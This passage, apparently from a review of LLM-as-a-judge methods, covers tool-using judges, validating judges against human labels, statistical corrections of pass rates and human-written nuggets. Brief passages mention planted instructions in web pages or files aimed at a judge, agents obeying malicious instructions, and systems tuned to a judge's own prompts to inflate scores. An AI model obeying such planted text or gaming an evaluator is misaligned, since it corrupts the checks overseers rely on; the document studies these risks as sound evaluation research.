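    return (xs[n // 2 - 1] + xs[n // 2]) / 2
```

The judge picks one claim at a time and tests it.

| Claim | Check | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works for an odd number of values | Run it on [3, 1, 2] | 2, which is correct | Continue |
| It works for an even number of values | Run it on [4, 1, 3, 2] | 2.5, which is correct | Continue |
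| It leaves the list unchanged | Run it on [3, 1, 2], then print the list | [1, 2, 3] | Fail the answer |

The last result is evidence from outside any model, because Python would have printed the same list whatever the judge concluded. A second model could have read the code and correctly objected that `sort` reorders the list, but its objection would still have been an opinion, open to the same errors as the first judge's.

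The judge model still chose the claims and the test values. If it had tested the third claim on [1, 2, 3], the list would have come back unchanged because it was already in order, and the judge would have passed a faulty function based on an accurate result. A tool therefore ends the chain of models checking models only for the exact point it tests.

A retrieved document also exists independently of the judge, but its author may have been wrong, or may have been another model.

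### The main designs

The survey sorts these judges by four features: tools, memory, planning and cooperation between models. Its definition of Agent-as-a-Judge includes judges that only reassess a verdict after reading another model's reasons, as in a debate. A judge with this label may therefore have no outside evidence.

In a sample of 34 tool-using judges, the most common tools were code execution and search. Some judges choose a tool by a fixed rule. VerifiAgent, for example, picks one according to the type of reasoning it is checking. TALE searches for outside facts when the model's own knowledge is insufficient. Other judges choose each check based on the previous result, or write new tests to expose a fault. According to an earlier version of the survey by You and colleagues, CodeVisionary judges code using execution, unit tests, a program that scans code for common faults, screenshots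 and web browsing.

HERMES translates steps of a mathematical argument into a formal language and checks them with a theorem prover. The prover is reliable, but it checks only the translation, so a translation error can make a bad step look valid.

### TIR-Judge

Access to a tool can raise or lower a judge's accuracy. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave existing models a Python interpreter and had them compare pairs of answers. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 54.9% on a coding benchmark and from 61.3% to 52.5% on one for instruction following. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained nine points on instructions that a program can check, but lost three on the original RewardBench. Gemini sometimes kept calling the tool until it reached the limit.

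The researchers therefore trained a judge, TIR-Judge, to use the interpreter. It practised on about 26,000 examples with known correct verdicts and could run up to three programs before each verdict. Its reward was

R = C × (0.1 + 0.9V)

where C is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. V is 1 if the code ran without errors, stayed within the limit, and the output had the required format. A correct verdict thus earned 1 or 0.1, and a wrong one earned nothing. For questions of safety and general helpfulness, V also required the judge not to use the tool.

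One version of TIR-Judge first learned from 10,000 examples generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, learned from its own successful attempts, favoring short ones. Training the 8-billion-parameter model cost about $340 with Gemini's examples and $690 without them.

In one test case, a user asked for a letter in all capitals with at least 40 Os. TIR-Judge's program counted 58 Os in the first answer and 60 in the second, but it also found lowercase letters in the second, so the judge chose the first. Qwen3-8B, the model TIR-Judge started from, counted without a program and got 23 and 20. It chose the second answer, partly because that answer supposedly contained more Os.

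Xu and colleagues also trained a version on the same data with the interpreter switched off. It was slightly better on chat and safety but less accurate on reasoning and instruction following, so the interpreter helped with those last two beyond the effect of the extra training.

### The survey's comparison

The survey collects scores for five of its agentic judges and three reasoning judges without tools. The table gives their accuracy on three sets of answer pairs.

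| Judge | Parameters | Outside tools | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | 8 billion | Python | 89.1% | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| Agentic Reward Model | 8 billion, plus helpers of 8 and 7 billion | Search, Python | 87.6% | 64.9% | 51.9% |
| Multi-Agent Verification | 8 billion | None (several model calls) | 82.9% | 66.9% | 44.8% |
| VerifiAgent | 8 billion | Search, Python, theorem prover | 68.9% | 60.4% | 45.5% |
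| Themis | 7 billion | Calculator and other services | 52.0% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| RRM | 7 billion | None | 82.2% | 70.4% | 67.0% |
| RM-R1 | 7 billion | None | 80.1% | 72.4% | 67.7% |
| Think-RM | 7 billion | None | 86.0% | 73.9% | 64.6% |

TIR-Judge clearly leads on RM-Bench but trails RM-R1 by one point on JudgeBench. The other four agentic judges did much worse there. Two scored below the 50% expected from guessing, which may reflect ties or missing verdicts as well as poor judgment.

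However, the table's JudgeBench score for TIR-Judge appears to be a mistake. The overall 66.7% and the four subject scores match those Xu and colleagues report for a 4-billion-parameter version that scored one answer at a time. The table's other TIR-Judge figures are for the 8-billion-parameter version that compared pairs of answers, and that version scored 72.0% on JudgeBench, ahead of RM-R1. But a 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 reached 78.4% without tools, so a larger model can still beat a smaller one with an interpreter.

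Even with the correct figure, the table is a weak test of how much evidence helps a judge. The judges use different base models and training, so the differences between them are not all due to tools. They also compare fixed pairs of answers, with no altered file or database to inspect, and a strong model can often solve the problem from the prompt alone. When the label records a preference, no program can determine the right label.

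The tool also has to supply the kind of evidence the judge lacks. TIR-Judge-Zero's tool is a Python interpreter, which can't look up facts. The judge scored about eight points higher than Qwen3-8B on JudgeBench's reasoning questions but less than one point higher on its knowledge questions.

### The original Agent-as-a-Judge experiment

In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested a judge on work where the evidence was in files. Three coding agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted 55 small AI development projects with 365 requirements in total, such as saving images of a given size in a particular folder. Three experts independently judged each requirement, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

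The agentic judge mapped the project's files, located those relevant to a requirement, read them and decided whether the coding agent had met it. The table shows how often each judge's verdicts matched the experts' consensus, with and without a log of the coding agent's steps.

| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, no log | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Agentic judge, no log | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
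| LLM judge, with log | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Agentic judge, with log | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| Average single expert | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Majority of the three experts | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

The MetaGPT column is the least informative because the experts found that MetaGPT had met only 22% of the requirements. A judge that always answered "not met" would have agreed with them about 78% of the time. On OpenHands, the same judge would have agreed with them about 57% of the time, barely less than the plain LLM judge without a log.

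With the log, the agentic judge matched the consensus more often than the average expert did, even though the experts had helped to form that consensus. A majority vote of the three experts matched it more often than the judge did.

Most of the improvement came from finding the right files. On OpenHands, agreement was 65.0% when the judge only answered the question, 76.0% with a map of the project, 82.2% when it could also read files, and 90.4% when it could locate the relevant ones. None of the modules ran the code, so the judge could see that a results file existed but could not rerun the program to check that it had produced the file.

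The agentic judge cost $30.58 and took 118 minutes. The plain judge took only 11 minutes but cost almost as much, $29.63, because it received a lot of unselected text. The experts spent 86.5 hours, which would cost $1,297.50 at the assumed wage of $15 an hour. That wage is very low for specialists, so the real saving from using an LLM judge would be larger.

### Verdicts that depend on an environment

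In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further by letting the judge work in a live environment. They collected 516 attempts by AI agents at 155 tasks involving web searches, files, databases and office documents. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's recorded actions to recreate the state it had left behind, so the judge could inspect that state before deciding whether the attempt had succeeded.

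The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for two models with and without tools.

| Task | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep web search | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Presentations | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
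| Text documents | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Both models did better with tools on every kind of task. This is stronger evidence for tools than the survey's table because the model stays the same. But the scores are modest. About half of the attempts at the file and database tasks were successful, and a judge that always answers "success" would get an F1 of about 67 on those tasks. The results for text documents come from only 24 attempts.

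A better model can also make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.1 without tools, which was higher than GPT-5 mini's average with them. More reasoning did not reliably help judges with tools. GPT-5 mini's score rose from 72.4 to 76.0 when its reasoning effort went from low to medium, then fell to 73.8 at high effort. Raising the limit on rounds of interaction did help, especially when the limit was low.

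In the search tasks of *AJ-Bench*, the judge's own model summarised long web pages before using them as evidence, so the summary could omit the decisive sentence. For the broad searches, the labels came from a majority vote of six models. The results for these tasks therefore depend more on model opinion than the results for files and documents.

A developer who knows in advance what counts as success can use a fixed program instead of a judge that chooses its own checks. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built such programs for 33 desktop applications in *OpenComputer*. These programs read saved files, settings and other data that a screenshot may not show. They agreed with human verdicts more closely than an LLM judge did, especially when success depended on small details of an application's state.

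AI agents wrote these programs, and the researchers used an LLM's verdicts on trial tasks to find faults in them, so models still influenced what the programs check. But a finished program applies the same test every time, and a person can inspect it.

The final state doesn't contain all the evidence either. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) had the same judge model look for harm done by AI agents, using the record of the agent's actions, access to the state it left behind, or both. With access to the state, the judge found many harms that it had missed in the record, which the agent had partly written itself. It found others only from the record, such as an agent obeying a malicious instruction without changing anything.

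The method that caught the most harm used two separate judges, one reading the record and the other reading the state, and flagged a case if either reported harm. A single judge given both sources made fewer checks and missed more harm than the pair. The drawback of using the pair was more false alarms, since on the set that included harmless cases, reading the state produced more of them than reading the record.

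### How tool use goes wrong

A check can be accurate and still test the wrong thing. Setia and colleagues describe fixed checks for stolen data that look for a file in one expected place. If the agent saves the data under another name, the check misses it. A judge that plans its own checks can make the same mistake, and its verdict may then look better supported than one made without any check.

Search results can be weak evidence. A judge that checks a dosage may find an outdated leaflet, or several websites that copied the same error. Counting those websites as independent confirmation would make the judge more confident without making it more accurate. For claims like this, the developer can restrict the search to expert-approved sources, though the judge may then find nothing on unusual questions.

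The judge can also misread a correct result. In one of Setia and colleagues' cases, an agent had deleted documents, but the judge that saw only the final state could not tell them from documents that had never existed. A copy of the original state would have shown that they had been deleted. In another case, the harm had not yet taken effect when the judge looked.

Zhuge and colleagues tried giving their judge a memory of its earlier verdicts, but left it out after finding that one wrong verdict could lead to others. Recording the raw result of each check alongside the judge's interpretation makes such errors easier to trace.

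Tools also create security risks. You et al. warn that a web page or file may contain instructions aimed at the judge, and that a judge able to change its environment may do damage. Read-only access limits the damage but doesn't stop planted text from influencing the verdict.

Each check also adds time, and often another model call. Setia and colleagues suggest running their state-reading judge once on a broad set of tasks, then writing fixed programs to detect the harms it finds, which developers can reuse with little time or computation. Those programs will still miss harms that the judge didn't check for and the developer didn't anticipate.

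## Checking and correcting the judge with human labels

A program can test whether a function works, but human judgment is the standard for whether a summary is clear or a reply is tactful. A developer therefore has to compare an LLM judge's verdicts on such qualities with human labels to see whether the judge is good enough for the task. The developer can also use the labels to correct a total, such as a pass rate, without changing the individual verdicts.

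### A validation procedure

A good score on a public benchmark isn't enough, because Norman and colleagues found that a judge can rank near the top on one benchmark and near the bottom on another. A developer can test the judge on the actual task as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the outputs that the judge will have to evaluate. If bad outputs are rare, add some from another source, such as user complaints, and record which ones they are.
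2. Have two or preferably three qualified people label each output separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts or explanations.
3. Run the judge with the model, prompt and settings planned for actual use.
4. Calculate kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, and the judge's error rates on good and bad outputs separately.
5. Repeat the check whenever the judge model, its prompt or the judged model changes.

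Suppose people call 100 outputs good and 100 bad, and the judge gives these verdicts:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 95 | 5 |
| Bad outputs | 40 | 60 |

The judge passes 95 of the 100 good outputs (95% sensitivity) and fails 60 of the 100 bad ones (60% specificity), which gives 77.5% agreement with the human labels and a kappa of 0.55. A judge that failed 40 good outputs and passed 5 bad ones would have the same agreement and kappa, but it would be too strict instead of too lenient. Sensitivity and specificity are needed to tell the two judges apart. With only 100 bad outputs in the sample, the true specificity could be between about 50% and 70%.

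If only the judge or its prompt changes, the developer can keep the labels and rerun the judge on the same outputs. Outputs from a new model need new labels, because a judge can be much better at evaluating one model than another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures this with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs equally often. When Gemma 4 31B judged answers to the same biology questions, its J was 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B.

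### The alternative annotator test

None of these figures has a fixed passing threshold. A kappa of 0.55 may be poor on an easy task but as high as any person could reach on a hard one. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) therefore compare the judge with individual annotators in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

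1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, measure how well the judge matches the remaining annotators, and how well the absent annotator matches them. For labels such as "good" and "bad", this is the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label.
2. Calculate ρ_judge, the share of items on which the judge matches them at least as well as the absent annotator does, and ρ_person, the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Equal matches count towards both.
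3. Test whether ρ_judge is significantly greater than ρ_person − ε, where ε is the shortfall the developer will accept because the judge is cheaper.
4. Do the same for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge matches the other annotators better than annotator A does on 15 of 100 items, A does better on 20, and they tie on the other 65. Then ρ_judge is 0.80 and ρ_person is 0.85. With ε at 0.2, the judge wins against A (p is about 0.007) despite being slightly worse, but with ε at 0.1 it doesn't (p is about 0.2).

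The choice of ε therefore matters a lot. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because replacing experts saves the most money. A developer who hires experts because mistakes would have serious consequences might reasonably want the smallest ε for experts instead.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompting method, but none passed on the tenth, MT-Bench. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, for example, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A developer should therefore test each criterion separately, because a judge can do well overall and still be unable to handle one of them.

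The test requires the same annotators to label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The method repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The judge passes if the increase in disagreement is reliably below 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so any fall in alpha must be less than 0.04.

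With step-by-step prompts, current and older models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each pair raised this to 95, though some of the increase may come from having several chances to pass. No model passed on persuasiveness with any prompt. Models that passed with 300 items usually also passed with about 100.

One image dataset had independent correct labels, so the researchers could check whether the test passed the right models. It passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations.

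### When qualified people disagree

When annotators disagree strongly, the original test is hard to pass because it is unclear whether the judge or a human annotator matches the group better. The newer test allows more loss as human disagreement grows, so a judge that answers at random can pass when human alpha is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the newer test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

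Disagreement is common even among people with relevant training. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three software benchmarks on which earlier studies had compared judges with the median human rating. In one, six volunteers rated how well 400 messages described changes to code. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of them, and their scores differed by at least two points out of four on nearly half.

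The median of several people's ratings is steadier than one person's rating, so a judge compared with the median has an advantage over people compared with one another. He and colleagues made the comparison fairer by comparing each person's ratings with the median of everyone else's. By this standard, the best judge from each original study did worse than people overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two methods that combine several model calls did not consistently do better.

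Judges can still appear to beat people on the most disputed items without having any skill. If a researcher selects items because certain people disagreed about them, those people will necessarily have low agreement on those items, whereas the judge's answers played no part in the selection. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place, that person showed the same apparent advantage on disputed code summaries.

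Sometimes more than one verdict is acceptable. According to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), a judge that does best when raters must choose a single option can be among the worst when the comparison allows several correct ratings. It helps to keep every rater's label instead of only the majority label, and to let raters mark more than one verdict as acceptable.

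The developer also has to find out why people disagree. If annotators read a vague criterion differently, the developer can rewrite it and have the sample labeled again. If they understand it the same way but have different values, someone has to decide whose judgment the system should follow. In simulations by Omar and colleagues with two groups of annotators, a model that followed only the larger group usually passed. Testing the judge within each group would reveal this.

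### Correcting the pass rate

A judge with known error rates can still give a useful total. Let θ be the true share of good outputs, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge passes a share Se of the good outputs and wrongly passes a share 1 − Sp of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate is

p = θ · Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms with θ gives p + Sp − 1 = θ(Se + Sp − 1), and therefore

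θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the judge in the table above passes 70% of a new set of outputs. The corrected rate is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.55, or about 54.5%. Of 1,000 outputs, about 545 are good and 455 are bad. The judge passes 518 of the good ones and 182 of the bad ones, 700 in total, but the correction doesn't show which of those 700 are bad.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. Raw pass rates are too high for weak models and too low for very strong ones. For the example judge, they switch from too high to too low at a true rate of 89%. Raw rates also understate differences. With this judge, a model that improves from 20% to 50% good outputs appears to rise only from 51% to 67.5%.

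The error rates come from a limited number of human labels, so the corrected rate needs a wider margin of error than the raw one. For n judged outputs, and human labels on m₁ good and m₀ bad ones, its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

With 10,000 judged outputs and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way. Judging a million outputs would barely reduce it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. A margin calculated from the raw verdicts alone would be less than one point, but it would be centered on the wrong value, 70%.

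The variance is divided by the square of Youden's J, so the margin grows quickly as the judge gets worse. Lee and colleagues suggest collecting about ten labels of each kind first, then collecting more of the kind that contributes more uncertainty. In this example, using 130 bad and 70 good outputs would reduce the margin by only about half a point.

It may be better to leave out the judge. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen outputs and the developer reported the share they called good, the margin of error would be 6.9 points. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected rate can be more precise than the human labels alone. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the task was easier.

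### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of evidence. It starts from the judge's average on many outputs and corrects it by the average difference between people and the judge on a small random sample:

estimate = (judge's average on all N outputs) + (average of human label − judge's verdict on n outputs)

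Suppose the judge passes 70% of 10,000 outputs. On 200 of them, people pass 54% and the judge passes 69%. The judge is 15 points too lenient on that sample, so the estimate is 70 − 15 = 55%. Its variance is

Var(judge)/N + Var(judge − human)/n

The first term is tiny when the judge has evaluated thousands of outputs, and the second is small when judge and people usually agree. A refined version, PPI++, takes a weighted average of this estimate and the plain human average. It gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative, so with the best weight a bad judge does no harm. For the example judge, the margins with 200 human labels are:

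| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Corrected pass rate | ±9.1 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.6 points |

One advantage of the corrected pass rate is that the labelled set doesn't need the same share of good outputs as the new set. If 90% of the labelled outputs were good, the example judge would pass 89.5% of them. Plain prediction-powered inference would then add the half-point difference to the observed 70%, giving 70.5%. The corrected pass rate would still be 54.5%, as long as the judge's error rates on good and bad outputs stayed the same.

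Fiedler tested what happens when those rates change, using Mistral Large to judge biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The estimates below are for Gemma's lead over Qwen. The true lead was 4.8 points.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
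| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using one set of error rates for both models made the result much worse than no correction. The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, so checking it for each model should have revealed the problem. In mathematics the two values were closer, and the difference could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were almost exactly level.

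Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each judged model, with margins of error, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers another estimator that accounts for the judge's error rates and can let them vary between groups of outputs.

### How many labels a judge can save

In the example, PPI++ makes 200 human labels as informative as about 308. The judge would have to be much better to make them as informative as 2,000. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024), which Kohli cites, proves that the gain is at most a factor of two when the judge is no better than the model it judges.

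They assume that verdicts are yes or no, that people label a random sample of the outputs, and that judge verdicts are practically free. They consider every method that gives the right answer on average and treats the judge as a black box. For all such methods, the greatest possible gain is

1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. They then assume that the judge agrees with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the judged model is right. Under that condition r² is at most 0.5, so the gain is at most 2.

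For example, suppose the model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge's verdict is also correct on 900. If all 100 of the judge's mistakes are accepting wrong answers, it accepts every answer and provides no information. If it instead accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, it also correctly rejects the other 50 wrong answers, and the gain is a factor of 1.25.

In the best case, the judge catches every wrong answer, so its 100 mistakes are all rejections of right ones. It rejects 200 answers, half of them wrongly, and the gain is 1.8. If the model gets better and the judge improves only enough to keep up, the best-case gain approaches 2 but never reaches it. Even when both are 99% accurate, the judge makes as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find.

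In the experiments, the gain mostly stayed below the limit of two, often by a wide margin. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B judged other models by treating their own answers as correct. The gain exceeded two only when the strongest judges evaluated Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's gains came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts raised the gain, to slightly above two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B.

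These models are old, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the model it judges, not on how good either is. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in principle raise the gain to four. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible where checking is much easier than doing the task, or where there is enough data to train a specialised judge. The limit applies to estimates of an average score, so it doesn't rule out using a judge to pick the better of two answers or to find outputs that a person should read.

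### Human-written nuggets

People can also contribute before the judge gives any verdict. To remedy circular judging, *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* has people list what an answer must contain. Researchers in information retrieval call each item a nugget. It can be a fact, or a question with its acceptable answers, and the basic score is the share of nuggets that a model finds in the answer. Dietz divides the work this way because people are better at deciding what is essential, while models are reliable at the tedious matching.

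For a report on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, one nugget was the question "How much did the court order Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson?" A report that leaves out the amount misses that nugget, however well written it is. The judge can check this without having the answer or deciding whether the question matters.

Nuggets are meant to protect against circular scoring, which can badly distort a judge's rankings. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of UMBRELA, a model judge that rates documents' relevance without nuggets. Under ordinary conditions, UMBRELA's rankings of search systems correlated at 0.89 with human rankings. When systems used the judge's own ratings to reorder their results, the correlation fell to 0.63, and to 0.38 among the ten best systems.

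To test nuggets, Dietz and colleagues used 19 report requests from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. Assessors had read the source documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi and written 10 to 20 nuggets per request without help from a model. Llama 3.3 70B did the matching and also checked whether citations supported the text. The researchers then built a report-writing system, Crucible, that could use the judge's prompts to discard sentences the judge would reject.

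Giving Crucible the prompts raised its citation score by 18% to 20%, but generally didn't raise the share of human nuggets covered. This is the study's best evidence that keeping the nuggets secret limits circular scoring, but it isn't strong, because a filter that only removes sentences is likely to lower coverage. Giving Crucible the nuggets themselves raised coverage by 44% to 59%. With both the nuggets and the prompts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. The researchers compared one of these reports with an ordinary one and could not agree on which contained more relevant facts.

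The experiments in this study support the claim that nuggets can protect a test while they stay secret and are hard to predict. Dietz's article cites the study for a broader claim, that human-written nuggets are an effective safeguard. However, the study covers a single collection and doesn't compare human-written nuggets directly with model-written ones. The RubricBench results are separate evidence that judges do better with human criteria than with their own.

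Nuggets that a model proposes and a person only approves offer less protection, because another model may come up with the same ones. People should therefore write the first draft and keep the final list away from anyone building or training the judged system. Developers also need to check the matching, which they can do by having a person mark which nuggets appear in a sample of answers and calculating the model's sensitivity and specificity from those labels.
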